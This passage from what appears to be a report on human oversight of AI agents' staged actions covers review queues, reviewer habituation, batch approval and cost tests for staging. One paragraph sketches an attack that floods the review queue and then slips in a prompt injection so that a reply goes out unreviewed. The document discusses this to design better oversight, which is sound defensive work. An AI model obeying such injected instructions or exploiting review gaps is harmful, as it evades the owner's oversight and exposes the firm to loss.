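A firm can also shorten the queue by asking for fewer reviews. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, developed a rule for doing this on social media, where software judges every post and sends some to human moderators. According to figures they cite, Facebook had 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts a month for each reviewer.

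Platforms typically send a post to a person when the software's estimate of its harmfulness falls between two fixed thresholds. Lykouris and Weng point out that fixed thresholds ignore how busy the reviewers are. Their rule sends a post to review only if

βrℓ ≥ Q

Here *r* is the expected harm per period if the software's decision stands, ℓ is how long people will keep seeing the post, and *Q* is the number of posts of the same type already waiting. The constant β sets the weight of avoided harm relative to congestion. As the queue grows, only posts with more at stake qualify for review.

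They also prove that sending no posts to review and sending all of them can both do badly. With no review, the software's mistakes go uncorrected. If every post goes to review and posts arrive twice as fast as a person can review them, the queue grows until most reviews come too late to matter. In a simulation where the number of available reviewers rose and fell, their rule performed close to an idealized benchmark with the same reviewing capacity, while five policies that ignored the queue did much worse.

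Suppose the owner adopted this rule, and βrℓ was 5 for a routine reply and 100 for a supplier payment. A new reply would go to the owner only if no more than five replies were already waiting, while the owner would review almost every payment. Because the rule counts each type separately, a large number of waiting replies wouldn't change the threshold for payments.

However, when a post skips review, the software's own decision applies, so the equivalent for a staged reply is to send it without the owner reading it. An attacker could exploit this by emailing the firm until the queue was full, then sending a message with a prompt injection. It would be safer for the agent to stop drafting replies to routine emails when the queue is long, so that the owner answers them directly or not at all.

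The results come from theory and simulation, using a model in which reviewers never make mistakes. The model therefore includes the delay from a long queue but not any decline in review quality. If tired or hurried reviewers miss more errors, a firm should start limiting the queue earlier than the formula indicates.

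## Do reviewers check less as approvals accumulate?

An owner who has approved two hundred of the agent's replies without finding a serious mistake may read the next one less carefully. Part of the decline could come from tiredness within a day, which *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models with a simulated reviewer. A slower decline over weeks or months would be harder to notice because sleep wouldn't reverse it.

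### What 400 repeat reviewers did

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. It uses the collection of agents' GitHub pull requests that Gong and colleagues also studied. Of the 2,494 people who reviewed these pull requests, 400 did so at least ten times. Those 400 wrote 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025, a median of 17 each.

Yu and colleagues split each person's GitHub reviews into an earlier and a later half, and found that the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. The other reviews were comments or requests for changes. Weighting each person equally makes the rise slightly smaller, from 30.5% to 36.6%. The approval rate rose for 52% of reviewers, fell for 28% and stayed the same for the rest.

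The team also ordered the reviews by how many the person had already written, and divided them into tenths.

| Measure | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words in those comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

By this measure, the approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and comments on specific lines fell by 22%. But the last tenth may come mainly from the most prolific reviewers, whose habits could differ from everyone else's. Comparing halves is a safer guide to how a typical reviewer changed.

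The median time from when a pull request was opened to when it was reviewed rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half to 13.5 hours in the later half. Yu and colleagues suspect that pull requests waited longer in the queue, not that people read them more slowly. GitHub doesn't record reading time, so the longer wait isn't evidence that reviewers became more or less careful.

### Did the reviewers change, or the agents?

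Yu and colleagues think habituation fits their results best. The main rival explanation is that the agents improved and reviewers rightly found less to object to. The share of drafts in which a reviewer finds a fault, *r*, depends on both:

r = p × d

*p* is the share of drafts that contain a fault, and *d* is the probability that the reviewer notices it. Between the first and last tenths, the share of reviews that requested changes fell by half. That would happen if reviewers became half as likely to notice faults, or if the share of faulty drafts halved. The companies behind the agents updated them during those months, and the study didn't measure code quality, so it can't separate the two explanations.

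Comments fell most among the people whose approval rates rose most. The researchers treat this as evidence that reviewers were checking less, because reviewers who had merely come to trust the agents would have approved more but inspected the code as closely as before. But a comment usually records a problem someone found, not how carefully they looked, so an equally careful reviewer would also write fewer comments on better code.

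Reviewers do not seem to have become more lenient about everything. The team tested this with 11,415 reviews of 6,618 pull requests that people had written in the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved agents' code less often than people's, at 30.7% against 37.8%. By June, the rate for people's code had fallen to 29.1%, about ten points below the rate for agents' code.

This is good evidence against general leniency, but improving agents would explain it as well as habituation would. The mix of work may also have changed. If developers gave their simpler tasks to agents, the changes they still wrote themselves would be harder to approve. The team compared monthly totals rather than following the same individuals, because too few people had enough reviews.

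Two other results suggest that the reviewers changed. In a separate statistical model for each person, the number of reviews they had written predicted approval better than the date did. If improving agents were the cause, approval should follow the date. However, each person's review count rises with the date, so the two are hard to separate with 17 reviews. People who reviewed several agents also became more approving of Codex, Copilot and Devin by similar amounts, between 8.7 and 9.8 points, which suggests that the person changed, unless all three agents improved at once.

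*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) provides some of the missing evidence on quality. The researchers used pull requests from the same collection and looked for changes that corrected them within 30 days of the merge. They confirmed such a fix for 3.68% of 2,012 merges by agents and 2.34% of 4,063 by people. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents, with a confidence interval from 1.10 to 2.39.

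Reviewers therefore had reason to be stricter with agents than with people, yet by mid-2025 they approved agents' code more readily. This makes it harder to attribute the whole rise to justified trust. But Takerngsaksiri and colleagues don't report whether agents' code improved over the period. They cite Duma and colleagues' finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review, so many of the faults may have reached the product without a reviewer seeing them.

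Agarwal and colleagues found that people left far fewer of agents' merged pull requests unreviewed in early 2026 than in mid-2025, and they note that this is the opposite of Yu and colleagues' result. Both could be true if people reviewed more of the pull requests but examined each one less closely. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that their comparison of agents and people reverses depending on whether the developer who started the agent counts as an independent reviewer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-generated code than with human-written code. They may have reviewed the AI-generated code more closely, or it may have needed more fixes.

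Reviewers clearly became more willing to approve agents' code during 2025, and some probably also became less careful. Nobody yet knows how much of the change was a mistake.

### Active reviewers who miss the fault

People can also review badly without first approving a long run of actions. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people who knew at least basic Python six short programming tasks and a coding agent to do them. The researchers made the agent's code correct in two tasks, visibly faulty in two and silently defective in two.

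Participants could hand in each task only after their code passed a set of automated checks. The visibly faulty code was hard to overlook because it failed these checks, but the silently defective code passed them. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions and didn't guarantee that the code was correct.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they didn't, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was barely higher when they had fixed the defect. Time spent was a better indicator of whether they had fixed it. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they did and 5.8 minutes on the others.

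In one task, the code had to total a customer's charges and subtract any refunds, but the agent's version ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again wouldn't necessarily reveal this, and neither would asking the agent to check its work. A participant could expose the defect by entering a charge and an equal refund, because the total should then be zero. The researchers traced how far people got in each of the 71 tasks:

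| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Added general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognize it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 65 of the tasks, people did more than the study required. Yet in 34 tasks, they approved the work without doing anything that could have exposed the defect. That amounts to rubber-stamping, even though they would look busy in an activity log. The number of tests someone runs is therefore poor evidence of effective review. Similarly, an owner who checks only the amount on a supplier's invoice will not detect a wrong account number.

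Programming skill seemed to help. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and the six beginners fixed 17%, while experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

The overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, since success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. The programs were short, and one participant admitted to trying less hard because the tasks felt unimportant. Four of the six tasks contained faulty code, a much higher share than agents would produce in real work.

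Reviewers' caution may fade quickly after a visible failure. In a single-session study, participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came directly after a visible failure, but in only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. Just six people contributed to the second figure, so the result needs repeating with a larger group. A single session also can't show how months of approvals affect a reviewer.

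### When review removes most errors

Medical dictation seems to offer a much more encouraging example. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. These figures, from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), are the shares of notes with at least one such error.

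In the original study, two groups reviewed 217 notes that physicians had dictated and software had transcribed. Professional transcriptionists corrected the text, and then the physicians reviewed and signed it.

| Stage | Notes with a clinically significant error | Number of such errors |
|---|---|---|
| Software's text | 63.6% | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 14.7% | 41 |
| After the physician signed | 7.8% | 21 |

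The transcriptionists removed 427 of the 447 errors that were caught. The physicians, whose position was much closer to that of an owner approving an agent's draft, removed about half of the errors that reached them. That was useful, but it was a far smaller reduction than the review article's summary suggests. Sixteen signed notes still contained the conspicuous blanks that transcriptionists leave for the physician to fill in, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant.

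The transcriptionists also had advantages that a reviewer of agents' drafts often lacks. Correcting text was their job, and they could compare it with the recording. The software made more than seven errors per 100 words, so they had good reason to expect mistakes. A good agent's drafts have few errors and read well. O'Kane and colleagues warn that a fluent note with a serious error may get less scrutiny than a rough one, and that omissions are especially hard to notice.

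### When checking less makes sense

If an agent rarely makes mistakes, checking its work less closely can be a sensible choice. A more careful check is worth its cost, *c*, only if

p × g × L > c

As before, *p* is the share of faulty drafts, *g* is the extra chance of catching a fault, and *L* is the loss if the fault gets through.

Suppose careful reading takes the owner two extra minutes per draft and raises the chance of catching a fault by 50 percentage points. If a bad reply takes 40 minutes to put right, careful reading is worthwhile only when more than 10% of replies are faulty. If a misdirected supplier payment causes a loss equivalent to 100 hours of work, careful reading is worthwhile when more than about one payment in 1,500 is faulty. As the agent improves, the owner could reasonably start to skim replies long before skimming payments.

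Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. Some reasoned this way, checking less when little was at stake or when the system had done well so far. Others didn't notice they were checking less until something went wrong, such as an AI citing an article that didn't exist.

Reviewers estimate *p* mainly from the faults they find, which is really *r*. If ten drafts in a hundred are faulty, a reviewer who catches eight of them will believe that about 8% are bad. If the reviewer becomes less attentive and catches only four, the agent will seem to have improved, which will appear to justify checking even less. Customer complaints can correct this impression when a reply is rude or wrong, but the firm may never learn of a leak of confidential information.

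A good record also provides little protection against an attack. An agent that almost never makes mistakes of its own can still follow a prompt injection in the next email it reads.

Some people stop reviewing altogether. In 80 of the 290 reports of file misuse that Zhong and colleagues analyzed, the user had switched on a mode that approved every action automatically, because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. Staged drafts don't interrupt the agent's work as those prompts did, but a long queue of drafts could also tempt people to approve everything without review.

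### Keeping reviewers attentive

Researchers have proposed many ways to keep reviewers attentive, but they have tested few of them on agents' work. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and auditing long runs of approvals. The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends these and several other measures, including regular breaks, planted errors and questions about the reasons for an approval. Neither paper reports a trial of these measures.

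Rotating reviewers would keep one person from approving the same agent's work hundreds of times. But it could move reviews away from the people who know the code best, and skill appeared to matter a great deal in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest alternating between work with and without AI, so a sole owner, who has nobody to rotate with, could write one morning's replies without the agent's drafts. That would at least keep the owner familiar with what a good reply requires.

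An audit of approval streaks would send long runs of approvals to a second person. A streak alone proves little, because a perfect reviewer also approves nearly everything when nearly everything is good. If 2% of drafts are faulty, the chance that any given 50 in a row are all sound is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

The second person must therefore look for missed faults, and should also recheck some approvals at random, since even a careless reviewer may reject the occasional draft. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance and that people may adapt to whatever the firm measures. For example, a reviewer could reject a harmless draft to break a streak of approvals.

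Requiring a reason for each approval could help if the reason has to name a check, such as "the account number matches the supplier's record." Mitchell and colleagues also propose that people record their own decision before they see the agent's, though they note early evidence that users dislike systems of this kind. Dissanayake and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which found that prompting people to think first can reduce overreliance on AI. That study concerned AI assistance with decisions, not an agent's finished drafts.

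Requiring an edit seems weaker than requiring a reason, because a reviewer can satisfy the rule by moving a comma. In the dictation study, physicians changed the style of about a third of the notes but left half of the significant errors that reached them uncorrected. Neither rule appears to have been tested on agents' staged actions.

A firm that plants faults knows how many there are, so it can measure *d* directly. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 55 programming students a tool that suggested one line of code at a time. They made some suggestions wrong on purpose, such as a line that counted down when the student needed to count up. Students who accepted more of the tool's suggestions with a single keystroke also tended to accept more of the planted ones (a correlation of 0.73).

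Part of that correlation is unavoidable, since someone who accepts everything will accept the planted lines too. Students who rejected the planted lines were hardly more likely to write a program that worked. Hutchison and colleagues used the planted lines only to measure attention and didn't test whether planting them improves it.

Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment comes closer to such a test. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, including any defects they had missed. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 10 of 36 (28%) to 18 of 35 (51%), and the improvement remained after adjusting for task difficulty. Participants got better at recognizing the defects but didn't check more often. One said the results had made them suspect a trap. However, every participant received this feedback, so practice alone might explain the improvement.

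Telling reviewers which planted faults they missed therefore looks like the most promising of these measures, and a trial with a comparison group could test it fairly easily. A small firm would need some time to learn much about one reviewer. If the owner caught eight of 20 planted faults, the owner's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 61%. If attention does fade after a single correct item, the faults might also have to be frequent, and each one takes time to review.

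A planted fault must never take effect, even if the reviewer approves it. The software that releases payments would need a list of the planted faults, hidden from the reviewer, and would have to block them.

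## Does approving in batches make review worse?

Approving staged actions in batches can mean at least three things. The owner may go through them in one sitting and decide on each in turn. The screen may show several side by side so the owner can compare them before deciding. Or the owner may approve them all with one click.

Reviewing drafts in one sitting spares the owner interruptions for the rest of the day, although attention may fade before the last item. Seeing drafts side by side makes an unusual payment easier to spot, but a poor draft can look acceptable next to a worse one. Approving the whole batch with one click is by far the fastest, largely because the owner can approve items without looking at them.

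No published experiment seems to compare any of these with one-at-a-time approval of agents' staged actions. The evidence is therefore indirect, and much of it comes from work very different from clearing an office queue.

### One click or eight

The closest test took place in a university data science class. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) had students write a short proposal. A language model then suggested eight revisions, four of them sound and four deliberately flawed, for example by citing invented research. The researchers randomly assigned students to one of three ways of responding.

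| How students responded | Students | Accepted all eight |
|---|---|---|
| Chose "all", "none" or "some" | 62 | 32.3% |
| Decided on each suggestion | 65 | 30.8% |
| Decided on each and wrote a reason | 64 | 15.6% |

Replacing one click with eight made almost no difference to how many students accepted everything. But the groups were small, so the true difference could exceed ten percentage points in either direction. A set-up error also stopped students who chose "some" from selecting more than one suggestion, so the study can't show whether the first group accepted more of the flawed ones. Nor did the study test the effect of displaying suggestions side by side, because all three groups saw the eight suggestions together.

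Requiring a reason had a much clearer effect. Students accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions when they had to write reasons and 65% when they only had to decide on each. They accepted sound suggestions at similar rates (86% with reasons and 81% without). Among students who didn't accept everything, requiring reasons raised the median time for all eight decisions from two minutes to five.

Many of the reasons were thin, such as "it's reasonable", and some students gave the same reason for rejecting every flawed suggestion. Requiring a reason may have worked mainly by slowing people down. Half of the suggestions were flawed, and the proposals were a class exercise, so the effect could be quite different for an owner whose agent is usually right. Still, the result suggests that separate buttons do little to improve review if people can press them without thinking.

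### Forty decisions in one sitting

During the Second World War, radar operators detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on watch. Psychologists call this a vigilance decrement, and many laboratory experiments have reproduced it. If it applied to staged actions, the last items in the owner's queue would get the worst review.

*Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) tested for the effects of fatigue in English breast-cancer screening, where two readers examine each woman's mammograms in batches with a median size of 35. If both readers work in the same order and tire towards the end, the last women in a batch get two tired readers. For a random half of the batches, the two readers therefore worked in opposite orders. Among 1.2 million women, the readers detected cancer in 0.88% with opposite orders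 and 0.87% with the same order, which is not a significant difference.

A later analysis of the trial's data found no sign of the expected decline. An individual reader was about as likely to detect a cancer in the fortieth case as in the first. But readers recalled fewer women for further tests as they went on, from 6.4% at the start of a batch to 4.6% at the fortieth case, and the recalls they avoided were mostly false alarms. Recalling a woman is roughly like holding back a draft for a closer look.

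The trial couldn't count cancers that both readers missed. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (2024), Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues added those that appeared within three years of screening. They followed readers through up to 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more. The share of cancers the readers detected still didn't change measurably as they worked through the cases. The recall rate fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, and the average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55.

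Norwegian data are less reassuring about long sessions. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance*, analyzed 2.9 million readings and estimated that radiologists detected 88.6% of cancers at the tenth case in a batch, 88.0% at the fortieth and 85.9% at the 150th. The study counted a cancer as missed only if the other radiologist caught it, and it did not experimentally control the order of cases. For a batch of forty, though, the decline is so small that the two countries' results hardly conflict.

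Interruptions may do more harm than a long session. In *Impact of Interruptions During Screening Mammography on Physician Well-Being and Patient Care* (Yoon, Ballantyne and colleagues, 2024), nine radiologists read the same 150 mammograms with and without interruptions. Their accuracy was 73.6% without interruptions and 69.5% with them, a barely statistically significant difference. The radiologists also found the interrupted sessions more tiring.

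These results favor reviewing in one sitting, but mammogram readers have advantages that the owner lacks. In England, they must read at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year. They have formal training and regular audits, and a colleague also reads every case. They look at one kind of image, whereas the owner moves between emails, code and payments.

Control over the pace may also matter. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest in the 2024 study that readers keep up their performance partly because they choose how long to look and when to rest. They cite a study of 22 airport baggage screeners whose detection declined over time mainly when images came quickly. An unhurried owner can probably review forty items in one sitting without much loss, but one who has to finish before a nine o'clock meeting may miss more problems as the batch goes on.

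Saving all the items for one review also works badly when they are steps in a single task. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, had 48 people supervise a simulated agent through tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Checking at chosen points during the task took 13.5% less time overall than checking only at the end, because people could stop an early error before the agent built on it. If the error came late, the extra checks took slightly more time than they saved. The time savings don't show whether people missed fewer errors.

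### Why rare faults get through

People are more likely to miss something they seldom see, which researchers call the prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, people looked for tools in images resembling X-rayed luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

One explanation is that people who rarely find anything give up each search sooner and want stronger evidence before they report a problem. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think the same two changes could explain why mammogram readers speed up and recall fewer women as a session goes on. Readers in England may still miss few cancers, because they start by recalling many women with only faint signs of cancer, and those are the recalls they drop. An owner who approves nearly everything from the start probably has no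 such weak objections to drop, so becoming slightly less willing to question a draft could mean missing a real fault.

If routine items are successfully sorted into a batch of their own, faults in that batch become even rarer, and the owner becomes more likely to miss each one. The sorting may still benefit the firm overall, since the owner has more time for the risky items. But the firm shouldn't assume that a quick skim of the routine batch will catch the few faults left in it.

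The luggage experiment used ordinary volunteers, who resemble the owner more than trained radiologists do. But the volunteers were looking for an object in a picture, and the effect could be much larger or smaller when the task is judging whether an email promises too much.

### Comparing items side by side

Some features are hard to judge without a comparison. In a 1996 experiment, Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Among people who saw only one dictionary, those shown the intact one offered more. People who saw both offered more for the larger one, because they could tell that 10,000 entries wasn't many.

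Comparison can also reduce bias. In a 2016 study of hiring decisions, Iris Bohnet, Alexandra van Geen and Max Bazerman found that people relied more on gender stereotypes when they judged candidates one at a time, and more on past performance when they compared candidates directly.

A $4,800 invoice is hard to judge in isolation, but it looks odd next to six earlier invoices for $1,600 each. Side-by-side display can also expose faults that no single item contains, such as two drafts that pay the same invoice, five payments that together exceed the bank balance, or pull requests that conflict with each other. *BulkPR-Bench* (2026) tests how well AI agents manage queues of conflicting pull requests and varies how many the agent sees at once, but it doesn't test human reviewers.

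The psychology experiments apply only partly here. Choosing the better of two candidates is a relative judgment, but the owner has to decide whether each action is acceptable, and all five payments could be wrong. If an attacker has changed every supplier's account number, the payments may look reassuringly consistent. The display can also draw attention to whatever is easiest to compare. A table of only suppliers and amounts, for instance, gives the owner no reason to think about account numbers.

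It would therefore be better to compare each payment with the supplier's record and past invoices, not only with the other payments in the queue. Nobody appears to have tested whether this helps people catch agents' mistakes, but it gives them information they would otherwise have to look up.

### Approving many items with one click

The best-documented case of bulk decisions is PXDX, a system at the American health insurer Cigna that ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on in 2023. Software checked whether each test or treatment was on Cigna's list of those accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If it wasn't, the claim went to a company doctor to sign the denial. Former employees said the doctors signed in batches without seeing the patients' records, and one said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

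Internal documents showed that the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours in total. Even five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours. A former executive who helped create the system said that reviewing every denial by hand would have required many more doctors.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said the system was meant to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so they didn't deny anyone care. The Hospitalist reported that two Cigna members later sued the company over the practice.

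The figures don't include how many denials were wrong. One patient, himself a doctor, appealed the denial of a $350 blood test, and an outside reviewer eventually ruled that the test had been necessary. But Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal, so the doctors who signed the denials would rarely have learned of a mistake.

Cigna's doctors handled far more items than an office worker would, and former employees said nobody expected the doctors to open the files. The case is too extreme to show how one-click approval affects a conscientious reviewer. It does show that people can sign off without any review when software makes the decision and the signer's screen leaves out the evidence.

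Agents can bundle decisions similarly. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Devin asks users to approve a plan instead of each step. Users can also write rules in advance, so that one decision covers even more actions. Among the first 94 participants in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), such rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach (actions beyond what the user had authorized) than approving actions individually.

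Only 16 of those people used rules, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Individual approval was also unreliable, since people who used it allowed 40% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Bulk approval of staged actions should have an advantage over advance rules because the actions already exist and the screen can show them.

### What to do with the forty items

Suppose twelve of the owner's thirty email replies acknowledge a message in the firm's standard wording, and the other eighteen answer individual questions. The twelve could share a decision. If reading each takes a minute, approving them together saves up to 12 minutes. If 2% of such replies are faulty, reading would catch half of the faults, and each one that gets through takes 40 minutes to put right, the expected cost of not reading them is

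12 × 0.02 × 0.5 × 40 ≈ 5 minutes

The twelve replies share standard wording, so a wrong link in it would go to all twelve customers. The owner should therefore read the shared text once in full, then check whatever differs between the replies. That takes much less time than reading twelve emails and should catch more errors than clicking "select all".

| Items | How to display them | How to decide |
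|---|---|---|
| 12 standard acknowledgments | Shared text once, with every difference listed | One decision, after removing any exceptions |
| 18 individual replies | One at a time, with the customer's message | One decision each, in one sitting |
| 5 supplier payments | In a table, beside each supplier's record and past invoices | One decision each |
| 4 pull requests | Separately, with a warning if they affect the same code | One decision each, in order if one depends on another |
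| 1 purchase | Alone, with the final price and delivery address | Its own decision |

Each payment needs a separate decision because one misdirected payment can lose far more money than the few minutes saved by bulk approval are worth. It also seems wise not to leave the payments until after thirty harmless emails. In the English data, readers recalled more women again after a break, so a short pause before the payments might make the owner more willing to question one. That is only a guess from a very different task, but a pause takes little time.

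Before a one-click approval, the screen should show the number of items, every recipient, and any link, attachment or wording that differs between items. The batch should exclude any item that an automated check has flagged. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to the software that runs agents, similarly suggests allowing one-tap approval only for unflagged requests. It also recommends putting the software's reason for requesting approval above the agent's description, because an agent can describe a dangerous command in calm terms.

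The list also has to stay fixed while the owner reads it. If a thirteenth reply arrives before the owner approves the group, it should wait for the next one. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* recommends giving every request its own identifier, so that an answer can't apply to a request the person never saw. The software should tie the approval to each of the twelve replies and let the owner remove one without rejecting the rest. In *BulkPR-Bench*, by contrast, a group of pull requests passes or fails as a whole, and a failed group leaves the queue along with any good changes in it. A person facing that choice would be tempted to let one doubtful item through to save the others.

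Showing more evidence for the remaining 28 items could make them more work to review. In Hossain and colleagues' study of approval screens, after only 12 decisions, people rated their workload at 43.0 with the detailed Consent Ledger and 27.3 with a plain prompt. The owner could reserve that much detail for the payments and for emails that contain confidential information.

If the queue regularly grows too long for this, the firm should reduce the number of items before it enlarges the groups. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes limiting each reviewer's load, with separate limits for different risk levels. When the load exceeds the limit, the system would slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers.

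## Which actions should be staged, and which should run without review?

Reviewing a staged action takes the owner's time and delays the action. A firm should therefore stage an action only if review is likely to prevent enough harm to justify the time and the delay.

### A simple cost test

Staging is worthwhile if

p × L × d > c

This is the earlier test for careful reading, applied to the whole review. Here *p* is the chance that the action is bad, *L* is the loss if a bad action takes effect, *d* is the reviewer's chance of catching it, and *c* is the burden of review, which now includes delay.

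Suppose 1% of the agent's purchases are wrong, each wrong purchase costs the firm $500, and the owner catches half of them. Review then prevents an average loss of 0.01 × $500 × 0.5 = $2.50 per purchase. If each review takes a minute of the owner's time, worth 50 cents, staging is worthwhile. But if the owner catches only 10% of the wrong purchases, review prevents an average loss of 50 cents, the same as its cost. If the owner catches even fewer, it would be better to let the purchases run without review, or to improve the review screen so that wrong ones are easier to spot.

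Delay can also make staging a net loss. If one purchase in 20 loses a $60 discount while it waits overnight, the delay costs an average of $3 per purchase. Staging then costs more than it saves, even if the owner catches half of the wrong purchases.

Suppose a bad reply to a customer takes 40 minutes to fix, as in the earlier example, and the owner again catches half of the bad replies. A one-minute review is then worthwhile only if more than 5% of replies are bad. Replies to individual questions probably exceed that rate, given how heavily clinicians edited AI drafts, but acknowledgments in the firm's standard wording may not.

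### Rare disasters and uncertain odds

A $500 loss in one purchase out of 100 and a $50,000 loss in one out of 10,000 both average $5 per purchase. The test treats them alike, but the second could close a small firm. The owner might sensibly review such purchases even when the average loss is too small to justify it. A spending limit enforced by the bank would be better, because it prevents the worst outcome even when the owner isn't paying attention.

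A good record also can't rule out a rare disaster. After *n* actions without a fault, the true fault rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After 300 payments without a fault, that limit is 1%. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the owner would need about 30,000 such payments, which would take 16 years at five a night.

When *p* is uncertain, the owner should use its average, not its most likely value. Suppose the owner thinks there is a 90% chance that the agent gets 0.1% of purchases wrong and a 10% chance that it gets 10% wrong. At the more likely rate, review prevents a loss of only 25 cents per purchase, so the owner would stop reviewing. But the average rate is 1.09%, and at that rate review prevents a loss of $2.73 per purchase.

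Review also helps the owner find out which rate is correct, a benefit the test leaves out. If the agent gets 10% of purchases wrong and the owner catches half of those, the owner has a 92% chance of catching at least one mistake in 50 reviews. This is a good reason to stage almost everything a new agent does at first, then stop staging the kinds of action where its record is good enough.

People may also disagree about which actions are risky. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, a language model played three kinds of reviewer and classified 125 actions by coding agents, such as installing a package. It called 87 of them safe as a "pragmatic" reviewer and 45 as a "cautious" one. Role-play by a model is weak evidence about people, but a firm with several reviewers would be wise to agree on which losses it wants to prevent before writing any rules.

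### When reviewing more catches less

The cost test considers each action separately and treats the reviewer's catch rate as fixed. *Oversight Has a Capacity* uses the same 125 actions to simulate a reviewer whose reliability falls as the number of reviews grows. After ℓ reviews, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

The reviewer's capacity, *C*, is the number of actions they can review before they start missing bad ones. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every bad action in the first 25 reviews. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%, where it stays.

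Software scores each action's risk from 0 to 100 and sends actions that score above a threshold to the reviewer. A dangerous action gets through if it scores too low to be reviewed or if the reviewer wrongly approves it. Lowering the threshold sends more actions to the reviewer, so fewer dangerous actions run without review, but the reviewer wrongly approves more of them.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if all are reviewed |
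|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, reviewing 64% of the actions lets through 42% of the dangerous ones, and reviewing all actions lets through 57%. Both figures are high partly because the test set is largely hard cases, which the software scores badly.

The decline in reliability is an untested assumption, and the simulation had no human reviewers. If reliability stayed constant, reviewing everything would always catch the most. The mammogram readers described earlier showed no measurable decline in the cancers they detected over a batch of forty. The formula also leaves out breaks, which might restore a real reviewer's attention. A firm therefore shouldn't adopt 64% as a target.

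The model is still useful because it identifies a cost that the simple test misses. Suppose reading one more routine reply lowers the owner's chance of catching a fault in each of five later payments by two percentage points. If each payment has a 1% chance of causing a $5,000 loss, that one reply adds an expected loss of

5 × 0.01 × $5,000 × 0.02 = $5

This is probably more than reviewing the reply would save. The owner can avoid this by reviewing the payments first or by not staging the reply.

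### Rules for skipping reviews

A firm that wants to review fewer actions needs a way to choose which ones to skip. Bindschaedler and colleagues, who designed the guarded commit, replayed past human decisions to test two methods. One reuses an earlier decision when a matching case comes up. The other uses a rule to let through any action in a given class that passes automated checks.

| Past decisions | How the software skipped reviews | Share skipped | Skipped cases in which the person had decided differently |
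|---|---|---|---|
| 33,056 pull requests by agents | Reuse, and a rule for documentation-only changes | 8.5% | About 1% |
| 236,532 machine-translated passages from Wikipedia articles | Reuse, and a rule for short passages | 25.0% | About 42% |
| The same passages | The short-passage rule alone | 8.2% | About 63% |
| 1,447 writing suggestions | Reuse alone | 72.0% | About 38% |

The 1% for code covers both methods together, but the documentation rule accounts for most of the skipped reviews. Reuse alone would have skipped only 0.9%.

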